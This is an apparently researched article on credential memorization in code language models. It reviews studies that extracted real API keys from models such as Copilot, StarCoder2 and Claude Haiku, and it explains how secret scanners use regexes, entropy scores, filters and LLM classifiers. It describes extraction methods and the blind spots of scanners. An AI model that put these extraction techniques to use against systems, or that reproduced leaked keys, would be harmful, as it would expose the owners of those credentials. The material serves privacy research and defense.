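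Guided search found more real keys than plain beam search, but a larger proportion of its plausible keys were invented. About 40 of every 100 plausible keys from guided search were real, compared with about 60 from plain beam search.

Guided search found 95 real keys in Stable Code, the smallest model, 210 in StarCoder2, and 358 in Code Llama. A member of StarCoder2's team had written that they removed API keys before training. The redaction evidently missed some, unless most of the 210 are harmless public examples.

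The type of credential mattered even more. In another test, with eight other types and 100 files for each, guided search found only 81 real keys in 4,000 attempts. Of its 1,139 plausible keys, 7.1% were real, close to the 7.4% for Copilot. The 81 included 47 Stripe keys for real payments, 23 client secrets that apps use with Google's login service, and 11 AWS key IDs. The researchers could not confirm any of the 101 plausible GitHub tokens the models wrote in this test.

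AWS key IDs were the most common of the eight types on GitHub, so 11 is surprisingly few. Nie and colleagues suspect that the models had mostly memorized the sample ID that contains the word EXAMPLE and is widely copied from Amazon's documentation.

### Public examples and repeated keys in the count

Stripe test keys were the largest group among the 1,076. Some of them may be the documentation examples that also came up in the Copilot test. Under Nie and colleagues' rule, such a key counts as real because Stripe accepts it. They excluded usage examples only from the keys they confirmed through GitHub.

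They also do not state whether a key that a model wrote for several files counts once or several times. If a model wrote the same documentation key for 50 files, that key could account for 50 of the 1,076, so the total is a poor estimate of how many different owners had a key exposed. The 100 real Stripe keys in the comparison of probabilities may also include repeats, but the Google and Tencent keys showed the same pattern, so the finding does not depend on Stripe alone.

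Keys that had expired and disappeared from GitHub cause an error in the other direction, because the researchers counted them as fake. They note that this matters more for older models, whose training data is more likely to contain such keys.

Researchers can also test for memorization without GitHub, by comparing a model with an almost identical one that has not trained on the same data. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues did this in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), using whole functions from the training data of four open models. OLMo-3-32B reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions almost word for word, but an earlier version, from before the training stage that included those functions, already reproduced 1.2%. Most of the matches were therefore either routine code that a good model can predict or code that the earlier version had learned elsewhere.

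Meeus and colleagues did not study credentials. A second model is less necessary for randomly generated keys, because no model can predict them through general skill.

### Two studies of newer models

The five models in the comparison date from 2023 and early 2024. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models, including some available only through a company's service. The researchers could not see the probabilities for those models and had to rely on the text.

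Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, looked for 15 kinds of personal and secret information, including secret keys, in the output of three OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models. A language model first removed values that looked like placeholders or had the wrong form. The researchers then searched for the remaining values on GitHub and kept those with between 1 and 100 matches. Two of the researchers read the matching code and decided whether each value was real. The researchers did not test any key against its service.

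| Model | Secret keys left after automatic screening | Keys with 1 to 100 matches on GitHub | Keys confirmed by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 318 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS | 184 | 14 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 275 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 328 | 10 | 9 |

Together the five models gave 1,147 candidate keys, and the reviewers confirmed 36 of them (3.1%). GPT-4o supplied only 42 candidates, which would yield about one confirmed key at the average rate, so its result doesn't show that it had memorized fewer keys than the others.

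The limit of 100 matches removes most of the documentation keys that complicate the earlier counts. It also removes real keys that have spread through hundreds of public files, the ones a model is most likely to memorize, so the 3.1% figure could be too low.

It could also be too high, because Ge and colleagues gave the models sample values for guidance, some of them from public data. A model that copied such a sample into its answer would produce a match on GitHub without having memorized anything. They describe no check that would rule this out.

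Most of the confirmed items in the study were names, email addresses, account names and other personal details. The reviewers also confirmed 50 passwords. A GitHub match is weaker evidence for passwords than for keys, since people choose many passwords themselves.

In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first ran a test with known answers. They created 100 keys at each of five companies (OpenAI, OpenRouter, Google, DeepSeek and Stripe), kept them private and trained three small open models on code that contained them. They then tried to recover the keys using only the text the models produced. Direct questioning recovered an average of 28 to 44 of the 100 keys per company, depending on the model, and the paper's own method recovered 35 to 49.

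The researchers' method recovered between 56 and 65 of the Google keys but at most 17 of the OpenAI keys. The models also still invented many keys. When they received code close to the original, about 24% of the plausible Google keys were real, compared with only 2% of the plausible OpenAI keys.

This test avoids the uncertainty of a GitHub search, because the researchers could compare every string with their own list. But the models had trained on these few hundred keys shortly before the test, while a key in an ordinary corpus is one string among billions of files. The recovery rates are therefore weak evidence about models trained on such a corpus.

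Zhao and colleagues therefore also tried three systems they had not trained. They report that Qwen3-27B produced two DeepSeek keys and one Google key, GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two DeepSeek keys. They found all six on GitHub. For ethical reasons they did not test whether the keys worked, and they masked the middle of each key in the paper.

The six keys are evidence that newer models, too, reproduce strings from public code. The keys can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Zhao and colleagues present them as representative examples and do not give the number of attempts. The researchers also do not report whether any of the keys came from documentation or a widely copied tutorial, and others cannot check because the keys are masked.

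None of these studies covers the flagship models that programmers use now, so they provide neither a rate nor a confirmed case of credential memorization for those models. The most recent commercial models they cover are GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller, cheaper models.

### Credentials in ordinary conversations with ChatGPT

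The researchers in all of these experiments were deliberately looking for keys, whereas most programmers just ask for code. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations of that ordinary kind in WildChat, the collection of chat logs through which the Infura key had spread. The conversations in WildChat date from April 2023 to May 2024, and ChatGPT wrote code in 82,843 of them. About three quarters of these used versions of GPT-3.5, and the rest used GPT-4.

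A search for strings that resemble keys flagged 1,380 conversations. Many of the strings were placeholders that ChatGPT had left for the user to fill in, so the researchers trained a classifier to remove them. It was right on 99.7% of the artificial examples built to test it, but did much worse on the real conversations. The researchers read the 209 conversations it kept and found actual credentials in only 111.

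In 84 of the 111 conversations, the user had supplied the credential. These conversations contained 34 different keys, because some users pasted the same key and request into several chats. When ChatGPT returns code containing such a key, it is repeating text from the conversation. Another model can still memorize a pasted key later if the conversation enters its training data.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not explain where the credentials in the remaining 27 conversations came from. They do not report searching for them in public code, and they judged whether a string was a real credential by reading it. Some could be memorized keys, and others could be convincing invented keys or example keys from documentation.

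Some of the 27 keys may have come from users after all. The researchers counted a key as supplied by the user if the similarity between ChatGPT's output and the user's text scored above 0.5. If ChatGPT repeated only part of a user's key or changed it, the score could be lower. The researchers also mention that some of the keys in the conversations are still in use, but they don't say whether any of the 27 are.

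Even if all 27 were memorized, that would be about one in 3,100 conversations with code. The true number could be higher, since the search covered only certain forms of credentials. Still, users were the main source of credentials in these chats.

### Credentials in commits made with Claude Code

Programmers increasingly let a coding agent edit their files, and the agent may then save the changes as a commit. According to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, GitGuardian found that in 2025, commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked credentials at about twice the baseline rate for public GitHub.

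That figure doesn't show how the keys got into the commits. A programmer may give the agent a working key and ask it to connect a program to a service, or the agent may read the key in a settings file and copy it into the code. Either way, the key is newly public and did not come from the model's training data. The agent may also write a made-up key as an example, which a scanner that identifies keys by their format could count as a leak.

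GitGuardian's explanation, as Help Net Security reports it, is that programmers who work with an agent set up projects and connect them to services faster, and publish working prototypes before anyone has decided where to keep the keys. The projects may also differ. If people use Claude Code more often for new programs that depend on several online services, those programs will contain more keys per commit no matter who writes the code.

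The types of keys also make memorization an unlikely explanation for most leaks. GitGuardian counted more than 1.2 million leaked credentials for AI services on public GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Leaks of keys for OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models through one account, grew more than 48-fold. Many of these keys must be recent, and a model can't have memorized a key issued after its training data was collected. To find any memorized keys among the leaks, GitGuardian would have to check which ones were in public code before the model was trained.

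## How scanners find a key: format patterns and randomness scores

A secret scanner works on finished text, so it can use only the characters of a string and the words around it, not a model's next-token probabilities. Scanners mainly use format patterns, which describe what one type of credential looks like; keyword rules, which look for a word such as "password" near a value; and entropy scores, which measure how varied a string's characters are.

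### The AWS pattern, piece by piece

A format pattern is a regular expression (regex), a short formula that a program compares with a text. The usual pattern for an AWS key ID is:

`AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}`

A matching string must begin with exactly the four letters at the start of the pattern. The square brackets stand for one character from a set, here any digit or capital letter, and the number in braces means that 16 such characters must follow the prefix. A match is therefore 20 characters long. A string with a lowercase letter after the prefix, or with only 15 characters there, does not match.

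Scanners recognize an AWS access key ID mainly by its prefix, AKIA. In random text of capital letters and digits, AKIA begins at about one position in 36⁴, or 1.7 million. The secret access key, which a program needs along with the key ID, has no such prefix. *Amazon Web Services Keys*, a documentation page from the security company Trellix, lists a pattern for the secret key that accepts any 40 characters from a set of letters, digits and three symbols. A Git commit ID usually has 40 letters and digits, so it matches too.

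The AWS pattern above also matches 20 characters in the middle of a much longer string, such as an encoded file. Scanners prevent this with a boundary check. Huang and colleagues required each match to be preceded and followed by a character other than a letter, digit, underscore, hyphen, slash, backslash or plus sign. GitLab's rule, in *gitleaks.toml*, is `\bAKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}\b`, where `\b` matches the start or end of a run of letters, digits and underscores.

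The two checks treat slashes differently. Base64, a common way to write binary data as text, uses letters, digits, the plus sign and the slash. The `\b` check can match 20 characters that happen to fall between two slashes in a base64 string. The stricter check rejects them, but it also misses a real key between slashes in a web address.

A pattern also finds only keys whose prefixes its author included. In GitLab's *Update AWS Secret Detection Pattern*, a customer complained that the company's rule covered only AKIA, while the open-source scanner Gitleaks accepted nine prefixes, including ASIA, which AWS uses for temporary keys. But the longer list also matches strings that do not grant access, such as user IDs, which start with AIDA, and role IDs, which start with AROA.

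Running a regex on every line of a large collection takes time. Gitleaks therefore lets each rule list a few keywords. It first searches for them with a plain text comparison, and runs the regex only if it finds one. For the AWS rule, the keyword can be the prefix.

### Why services add prefixes and checksums

Until 2021, many of GitHub's tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). GitHub explained when it changed the format that these tokens looked exactly like SHA hashes, which Git and many other programs compute from a file's contents to identify it. A scanner that flagged every such string would also have flagged every commit ID.

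The new tokens begin with a prefix that shows their type. GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) lists prefixes such as `ghp_` for personal access tokens and `gho_` for OAuth access tokens, which apps use to act for a user. GitHub chose the underscore because standard base64 does not use it, so a random string in that encoding cannot contain one of these prefixes. Accidental matches are still possible in the base64 variant for web addresses, which does use underscores. GitHub forecast that the prefix alone would bring its scanner's false positive rate down to 0.5%.

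The last six characters of a GitHub token are a checksum, a short code computed from the characters before it. To produce a personal access token, GitHub generates 30 random letters and digits, applies the standard CRC32 formula to them, and writes the result using the same set of 62 letters and digits. The full token has 40 characters: the prefix `ghp_`, the 30 random characters and the six-character checksum. Another scanner, *keyhog-scanner*, checks this structure. According to its source code, it removes `ghp_`, computes the checksum of the next 30 characters and compares it with the last six.

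If someone types 36 arbitrary letters and digits after `ghp_`, the last six have a one in 62⁶ chance, about one in 57 billion, of being the correct checksum. A scanner can therefore reject almost every made-up token without contacting GitHub. But CRC32 is public and involves no secret, so anyone can write a program that generates tokens with correct checksums. The checksum also stays the same when the owner revokes the token, so it does not show whether the token still works.

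The new tokens are harder to guess than the old ones, even though six of their characters are a checksum. The old format had 16 possibilities for each of 40 characters, or 160 bits, and the new one has 62 possibilities for each of 30 random characters, or about 178 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible tokens.

Other services have followed. The main registry of JavaScript packages, npm, adopted the same design and checksum, according to GitHub's *Announcing npm's new access token format*. Vercel, a web-hosting company, also made its keys recognizable by sight, as described in its *Introducing new token formats and secret scanning*. When GitHub's scanner finds one in a public repository, Vercel now revokes it automatically.

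Scanner patterns need updating when token formats change. In April 2026, GitHub began issuing tokens of about 520 characters for app installations, according to Doolpa's *GitHub Begins Rollout of New 520-Character Installation Token Format Today (April 2026)* (2026). A rule that matches only `ghs_` followed by exactly 36 letters and digits and then a boundary will miss them.

### How precise hand-written patterns are

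The 18 patterns that Huang and colleagues wrote for the Copilot test had an average precision, or share of correct matches, of 0.992. The researchers checked up to 100 files for each pattern. Sixteen patterns had only correct matches, while the pattern for Stripe test keys had a precision of 0.98 and the one for eBay client IDs had 0.87. The wrong matches were function and variable names, or parts of longer random strings.

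The eBay pattern has no fixed beginning. It starts with two groups of eight letters, digits, underscores or hyphens, and its only fixed part is `-PRD-` in the middle. That may explain why it did worse than the others.

The 0.992 figure counts a match as correct if it was a string of the right format. The researchers did not test in this part of the study whether any service accepted the strings. They also could not measure recall, the share of all real credentials that a scanner finds, because GitHub search does not list the keys that a pattern missed.

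The types they chose also favored a high score. They left out types that GitHub search could not handle, such as Mailchimp keys, which are 32 hexadecimal digits followed by `-us` and one or two digits. The search needs a distinctive piece of text to narrow down the files, and `-us` is too common. Patterns for credentials with so little fixed text, or none, would probably be less precise.

### Keyword rules

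Many credentials, including most passwords, have no fixed format. A keyword rule finds them through the code around them, since programmers tend to give variables descriptive names, as in `db_password = "summer2019"`.

The test files of Gitleaks contain a complete rule of this kind. It looks for one of nine words: key, api, token, secret, client, passwd, password, auth or access. Up to 20 more letters, digits, spaces or similar characters may follow the word, so a name like `password_for_backup` also matches. An assignment sign, such as an equals sign or a colon, must come next, followed by a value of 10 to 150 characters with an entropy score of 3.5.

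Such a rule allows only letters, digits, hyphens, underscores, dots and equals signs in the value, so it misses a quoted password with an exclamation mark in the middle. It also misses the many AWS secret keys that contain a slash or a plus sign.

The keyword detector in *detect-secrets*, an open-source scanner from the review site Yelp, checks only the variable's name. It can find a weak password such as "le3tc0de" that no test for randomness would flag, but it also flags dummy values unless the user adds filters. The documentation gives `login = "hunter2"` as an example of a password the detector misses, because "login" is not one of its keywords.

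Scanners also use keywords to make weak format patterns usable. In *SecretSifter*, Gorijala (2026) describes a web traffic scanner with 134 rules for credentials that have a recognizable format. Another 52 rules, for services such as Twilio and Snowflake, apply only if the service's name or a similar word appears near the value.

### Shannon entropy

The words and names in a program repeat certain letters more often than randomly generated keys do. An entropy score uses this difference. It is the Shannon entropy of the characters in a string:

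$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

The sum is over the distinct characters in the string, and $p(x)$ is the fraction of the string's characters that are $x$. The result is in bits per character. A string that repeats one character has an entropy of 0, and entropy rises as the string contains more distinct characters in more equal numbers.

Huang and colleagues removed the prefix before they calculated the score, because it is the same in every key of a type and says nothing about randomness. In their example, AKIAXXXXXXXXXXXXBBBB, this leaves 12 X's and four B's, with shares of 0.75 and 0.25:

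$$H = -(0.75\,\log_2 0.75 + 0.25\,\log_2 0.25) \approx 0.81$$

The score is very low, so an entropy filter removes this string.

AWS's documentation uses AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE as a sample ID. Of the 16 characters after the prefix, O, N and E occur twice each and ten others occur once:

$$H = 3 \cdot \tfrac{2}{16}\log_2 8 + 10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{16}\log_2 16 = 1.125 + 2.5 = 3.625$$

This dummy key passes a threshold of 3.5, and raising the threshold would not solve the problem because the dummy looks as random as a typical real ID. If all 36 characters are equally likely, 16 random ones score about 3.6 on average. A scanner that applied the 3.5 threshold to such 16-character endings would drop about 22% of the real IDs and keep the dummy. Scanners remove the sample key with separate filters for words such as "example," as Semgrep's *detected-aws-access-key-id-value* does.

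The formula fails here because it counts characters but ignores their order. ABCDEFGHIJKLMNOP contains 16 different characters, so it scores 4.0, the highest possible value for its length, even though its letters are in alphabetical order. Huang and colleagues needed a separate filter for such sequences.

A string's entropy score differs from the 178 bits that GitHub gives for its tokens. GitHub's figure is based on how it generates tokens, so it is the same for all of them. A scanner has to estimate randomness from the string alone, and with only 16 characters that estimate is rough.

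### Thresholds and the limit set by length

A string has the highest possible score for its length when all its characters are different. Each of its $n$ characters then has a share of $1/n$, and the formula gives

$$H_{\max} = \log_2 n$$

A threshold therefore also sets a minimum length. A string needs at least $2^{4.5} \approx 22.6$ characters to reach 4.5 bits, so a scanner with this threshold cannot flag a string shorter than 23 characters. For a threshold of 3.5, the minimum is 12.

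The size of the alphabet also limits the score. Hexadecimal strings use only 16 characters, so they cannot score above $\log_2 16 = 4$, however long they are. *detect-secrets* therefore has two default thresholds, 4.5 for base64 strings and 3.0 for hexadecimal ones. An AWS key ID has 20 characters and cannot score above 4.32, even with its prefix, so the base64 test never flags one at the default threshold. The tool has a separate detector that uses a format pattern to find AWS keys.

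Gitleaks lets each rule set a minimum randomness score for the part of the match that holds the credential, or omit it, and has no general threshold. The sample finding in its documentation, `cafebabe:deadbeef`, scores only 2.61, but Gitleaks reports it because it matches the format rule for a particular product. The keyword rule in the test files has a minimum of 3.5 because many harmless values also appear next to words such as "key." Gorijala's scanner also uses 3.5 as its default. TruffleHog, the scanner behind the large counts of live keys, uses a separate detector for each type of credential and, where possible, checks whether the credential still works. It has no single default minimum.

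According to the documentation of IBM's *detect-secrets*, a modified version of Yelp's tool, a lower randomness threshold finds more credentials but also produces more false alarms. Huang and colleagues derived their threshold from the data. The strings from Copilot that had the right format had an average score of 4.46, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the researchers removed those more than three standard deviations below the average. The resulting threshold of 2.34 removes strings like the one with 12 X's but keeps AWS's sample ID.

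### Harmless strings that score high and credentials that score low

The table compares some typical strings. For random strings, it gives an approximate average.

| String | Characters | Entropy score | Reaches 3.5? | Reaches 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `hunter2` (password) | 7 | 2.81 | No | No |
| `summer2019` (password) | 10 | 3.12 | No | No |
| `getDatabaseConnectionString` (function name) | 27 | 3.59 | Yes | No |
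| Random ending of an AWS key ID | 16 | 3.6 | Usually | Never |
| Git commit ID, or a GitHub token in the old format | 40 | 3.7 | Nearly always | Never |
| Base64 hash of a software package | 44 | 4.9 | Yes | Nearly always |
| Image encoded in base64 | Thousands | Almost 6 | Yes | Yes |

Hashes score high because hash functions are designed to produce random-looking results. Software projects contain many hashes. For example, projects written in Go usually have a `go.sum` file that lists a hash for each package they use. Gitleaks and similar scanners skip such files by name, according to *Rare Not Random*, an article about better filters for scanners. Encoded images score even higher because image formats compress their data, which leaves few regularities.

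Identifiers are another source of false alarms. A UUID is a long ID, made mostly of random hexadecimal digits, that programs give to database records, devices and other things. According to Safety CLI's copy of the changelog for Yelp's scanner, one change made the base64 test ignore UUIDs, and another made the entropy tests skip lines containing "id". The UUID exception matters for users who set the threshold below its default of 4.5. A UUID in its usual form cannot reach the default, because it has at most 17 different characters and so cannot score above 4.09. Skipping lines with "id" is riskier, because a credential may be on the same line.

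Passwords that people choose tend to score low. Yelp (2018) acknowledged when introducing its scanner that the entropy test would miss bad passwords because the formula assumes some randomness. Short passwords also score low, even when they are random. Lykousas and Patsakis (2023), in *Tales from the Git*, collected passwords from about 30 million files on GitHub and removed machine-generated strings and known default passwords. Of the 439,204 different passwords that remained, 53.46% had ten characters or fewer. A string of ten characters cannot score above 3.32, so more than half of these passwords would fail a threshold of 3.5 even if their owners had picked every character at random.

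The Gitleaks keyword rule has this problem. Its regex accepts values of 10 or 11 characters, but its entropy minimum rejects them all. For example, the rule does not report `db_password = "summer2019"`, even though the keyword matches and the value is long enough. The keyword detector in detect-secrets does not check the value, so it has no such limit.

Lykousas and Patsakis found patterns and entropy unsuitable for passwords and used two neural networks instead. One classified the lines around a string, and the other classified the string itself as a password, a machine-generated key or ordinary text.

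Another alternative is to replace only the entropy score. *Rare Not Random* proposes measuring how efficiently a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for a language model, can represent a string. A tokenizer has learned common sequences of letters from a large amount of text, so it needs few tokens for `getDatabaseConnectionString` and many for a random string of the same length. Dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens gives a score that, unlike entropy, depends on the order of the characters. Help Net Security's *Betterleaks* reports that Zach Rice, who wrote Gitleaks, uses this score instead of entropy in a new scanner.

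### What the two methods can tell about a model's output

A memorized key and an invented key of the same type have the same prefix, alphabet and length, and both usually have a high entropy score. All of Copilot's plausible keys passed the format and entropy filters, whether or not Huang and colleagues then found them on GitHub.

Entropy helps a little in distinguishing real keys from invented ones, because models tend to repeat characters when they invent a key. One of the suggestions shown in the paper is AKIA followed by `3A` eight times, which scores 1.0 and fails the filter. Another ends in `JX5Q5QZ2J6Z7VJ5Q` and scores 2.98. Fewer than one in a hundred random endings score that low, so this key is probably invented too, but it passes because the cutoff is 2.34. A cutoff high enough to remove it would also remove some real keys.

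A key with a high entropy score can still be easy for a model to memorize. Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs*, found that some of the credentials that code models memorize most easily look random character by character but are much less random as sequences of tokens. A filter like the one in Betterleaks might therefore be weakest on some of the keys that models are most likely to reproduce, although its score differs from the measure Chen and colleagues used.

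The last six characters of a GitHub token are a checksum, which can help distinguish copied tokens from invented ones. A model that invents a token one character at a time has almost no chance of getting the checksum right unless it runs a program to compute it, whereas an exact copy of a real token always passes. In the Copilot test, 27% of the suggestions for personal access tokens were plausible, but the four filters did not include a checksum test. Such a test would have identified nearly all the invented tokens without a search of GitHub, and it would have recognized copied tokens that were no longer public. Most of the other 17 patterns describe keys with no known checksum, so a string's format and entropy can't show whether it was copied or invented.

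## Telling real keys from placeholders and invented keys

A string can match a key format and pass an entropy test but still be a dummy from a manual. Scanners therefore run further checks to separate real keys, which a service has issued, from placeholders. A scanner may still flag a dummy as a leak, or dismiss a real key because it contains a word such as "test" or sits in an example file. A false alarm takes a few minutes to review, but a dismissed key can go unnoticed for years because the scanner raises no alert.

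*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) reports a test of several scanners on 292,527 lines from four open-source projects, mostly in Python. One scanner raised ten alerts, all of them false. Six, rated critical, were for a database address template with the words "username" and "password" in brackets in place of a login. Three were for passwords in doctests, usage examples in a program's comments that also serve as tests. The last was for a constant listing the characters allowed in a web address, which scores high on entropy because no character repeats. Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised six to seven times as many alerts per line.

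### The usual filters and their mistakes

Most scanners use some of the five filters below.

| Filter | Correctly drops | Gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated characters | `AKIAXXXXXXXXXXXXXXXX` | Drops a real key for the email service Sendinblue that has `7777` among its 64 hexadecimal digits |
| Runs such as ABCD | `sk_test_` followed by the letters a to x | Drops `orders1234`, the password of a working database |
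| Dictionary words | AWS's sample ID, which ends in EXAMPLE | Drops a real eBay client ID, which contains names by design |
| List of known examples | The same AWS sample ID | Keeps that ID if someone has changed one character |
| Path exclusions | A dummy private key in a `test` folder | Drops a live password in `tests/settings.py` |

Huang and colleagues checked the keys that Copilot suggested for six patterns: four identical characters in a row, four consecutive characters in ascending or descending order, a two- or three-character group that occurs three times in a row, and a four-character group that occurs twice in a row. Many of the suggested Slack webhooks failed this check because they contained "xxxx" or "0000".

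Random keys contain such patterns by chance, and the risk depends on the key's alphabet and length. A real AWS key ID has a less than 0.1% chance of failing one of the six tests. The chance is about 3% for a Sendinblue key, which has 64 characters from an alphabet of 16.

Checking keys against a list of known examples rarely filters out a real key, because only whole strings match, but someone has to compile the list. A shortcut is to add every key that appears in very many files, which would catch most documentation keys but also filter out leaked keys that have spread widely, such as the Walk Score key from Leon's scan.

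Path exclusions are the least precise of the five because they ignore the string itself. They also fail to filter out many dummies. Doctests usually sit in ordinary source files, so excluding the `tests` folder would not have prevented the three doctest alerts. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of leaks in the source files of scientific papers, cites an earlier manual analysis that found scanners miss credentials partly because they skip some file types.

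Small error rates also add up when a scanner chains many filters. CredSweeper, an open-source scanner, removes a candidate if any of 21 filters matches it, according to its documentation, *Overall Architecture*. If each filter wrongly dropped 0.5% of real keys, independently of the others, the chain would lose about 10% of them.

### What a word filter costs

Huang and colleagues drop a candidate if it contains a word of four or more letters from a list of common English words from popular programming languages. "EXAMPLE" caused the most rejections. They chose the four-letter minimum in a preliminary test on Tencent Cloud key IDs, which consist of the prefix AKID and 32 random letters and digits.

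An estimate shows why shorter words would not have worked. Suppose the list contains 1,000 four-letter words and the filter ignores case. A random character then matches a given letter with a probability of 2/62, or 1/31, and a word can start at 29 places in the key. The chance that a real key contains a listed word is about

$$\frac{29 \times 1000}{31^4} \approx 3\%.$$

With 500 three-letter words, the chance would be about 40%. Longer words add little to this, since each extra letter makes a random match 31 times less likely.

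A loss of 3% hardly matters to a researcher studying whether a model memorizes keys at all. But a company that relies on the filter to catch leaks will get no alert for three of every hundred leaked keys of this type.

Some key types contain words by design. Midtrans sandbox keys begin with "SB-Mid-server", and Google's client IDs end in "apps.googleusercontent.com". A word filter that checked the whole string would reject all of them, so Huang and colleagues removed the fixed part first. This doesn't help with eBay's client IDs, where the words are in the variable part and often name a person or a place. They exempted that type from the filter, so dummy eBay IDs that contain words passed as well.

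Passwords are even harder to tell from placeholders than keys are, because people build them out of words. `mongodb://username:password@server` is usually a template, but a real connection string looks much the same if the database's owner chose "password" as the password.

### A working example, a perfect invention and a near miss

Some strings get past all of these filters, and for some the correct classification depends on its purpose. The two example keys from Stripe's documentation that the Copilot test turned up also pass authentication. A search for leaks should ignore them, but a count of memorized or working keys should include them, preferably in a separate column.

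No filter has a reason to drop an invented key with a perfect format, unless its type has a checksum, as GitHub tokens do.

A memorized key with one wrong character looks invented because the service rejects it and an exact search of public code finds nothing. A GitHub token with such an error also fails its checksum, just as an invented one does, because CRC32 detects any change to a single character.

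An approximate search would identify such keys. An AWS key ID has 16 variable characters with 35 alternatives each, so 560 other strings differ from it in one place. Even if public code contained a billion different key IDs, the chance that an invented one would come within one character of any of them is

$$\frac{561 \times 10^9}{36^{16}} \approx 7 \times 10^{-14}.$$

A near match is almost as good evidence of memorization as an exact one. Researchers could find near matches by searching for each half of the string separately, because a single wrong character leaves one half intact. Huang and colleagues searched only for exact matches, so any near matches among Copilot's suggestions are in the group that looks invented.

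### Classifiers that read the surrounding code

The filters classify a string by its characters or location. A person would also read the surrounding code and notice a comment such as "replace this with your own key" or a call that sends the string to a payment service. Several research groups have trained language models to do the same.

Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, used SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 candidate strings from 818 public GitHub repositories. Its makers found the candidates with 761 regular expressions, then read the code around each one and judged 15,084 to be real. Rahman and colleagues gave a model each candidate with a 200-character window of surrounding code and asked it to label the candidate "secret" or "non-sensitive".

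Without further training, LLaMA-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, reached an F1 of 0.41 on 1,500 credentials and 1,500 other strings. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the model reached 0.79, and GPT-4o reached 0.94. After training on 24,000 labeled candidates, the small model reached 0.985, with 4 false alarms and 37 missed credentials. A 300-character window raised its F1 to 0.988.

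The test may have been easier than scanning a new project. Rahman and colleagues do not report keeping all the strings from one repository together when they split the data into training and test sets. If a repository contained the same key in several files, the same key could have been in both sets. They also acknowledge that the models may have processed the same public code before the experiment.

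Some of the answers the researchers count as correct are debatable. The model labeled one of the Stripe documentation keys a secret. It also labeled a login function that accepts the name "user123" and the password "password" as harmless. The function probably comes from an exercise, but a program that contained it would let in anyone who typed that name and password.

The 37 misses included keys beginning with `pk_test_`, a type that Stripe intends for public web pages. SecretBench labels these keys as sensitive, but the model classified them as non-sensitive. In a few other cases, the model gave different answers for the same string in different files. The researchers attribute this to minor differences in the surrounding code, rather than to a difference that would justify it, such as one file being a tutorial and the other a working program. They did not test whether any of the strings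 worked.

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) also separates credentials from harmless identifiers, in the JavaScript that 113 business applications send to their users' browsers. A language model extracted every value it classified as a serious secret, and human reviewers added 27 that it had missed, for a total of 194. The model found about 86% of the credentials on the final list. The study excluded certain identifiers for Microsoft's Azure cloud that look like credentials but are public by design.

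### Checking how a project uses the value

A private key often fills a whole file, so there is no surrounding code to read. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, describe a system that also examines the rest of the project. TruffleHog supplies the candidates, and several agents based on GPT-4o then check them at up to three levels:

1. The string itself: does it have the right format, and does it contain placeholders such as "username"?
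2. The text around it: does a comment or a manual present the string as an example?
3. The project: which other files refer to the value, and what do they do with it?

In one case, Argus found a private key in a file. Another file, `pay.py`, loaded the key next to a public key for the payment service Alipay, and nothing suggested a test, so Argus reported a leak.

Wang and colleagues tested Argus on 97 candidates, which they describe as 57 real credentials and 40 false ones. They report 96.36% precision and 94.64% recall. These percentages correspond to 53 credentials found, 3 missed and 2 false alarms, so the calculation seems to have used 56 real credentials rather than 57. With so few cases, one more miss would lower recall by almost two percentage points.

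The researchers also tested the system with parts of it switched off. The precision and recall they report for these versions appear to count correct rejections as credentials found, so they are not comparable with the main result. Readers can still calculate the underlying errors from the percentages.

| Levels in use | False alarms | Missed credentials | Correct verdicts out of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
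| String only | 19 | 4 | 74 |
| String and nearby text | 15 | 7 | 75 |
| String, nearby text and project | 2 | 3 | 92 |

Reading the nearby text removed four false alarms but added three misses. Nearly all of the improvement came from the project-level check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this check doesn't help when no other file mentions the key. It also can't be used on a code sample in a chat answer, because there is no project to search.

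In a second test, Argus rejected all 20 false secrets from well-known projects, while GPT-4o on its own rejected 11. The set contained no real credentials, so a program that rejected everything would also have scored 20.

### Privacy Filter and CredData

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is an open model that marks personal details and credentials in text so that another program can remove them. It has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. It labels every token in a text, unlike Rahman and colleagues' classifier, which classifies strings that a regex has already found. The definition of Privacy Filter's credential label excludes placeholders and sample keys.

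de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on part of CredData, a collection of more than 11,000 code files from 297 repositories. Human labelers marked suspicious lines in these files as true credentials, false ones or unclear cases. Depending on the version of the collection, 6 to 10% of the labeled lines contain a true credential.

Measured by tokens, Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the credential text (recall), and 74.7% of what it marked was credential text (precision), for an F1 of 0.842. When it had to mark the exact beginning and end of each credential, its F1 fell to 0.617. The token score gives more weight to long credentials, since a private key has many more tokens than a password.

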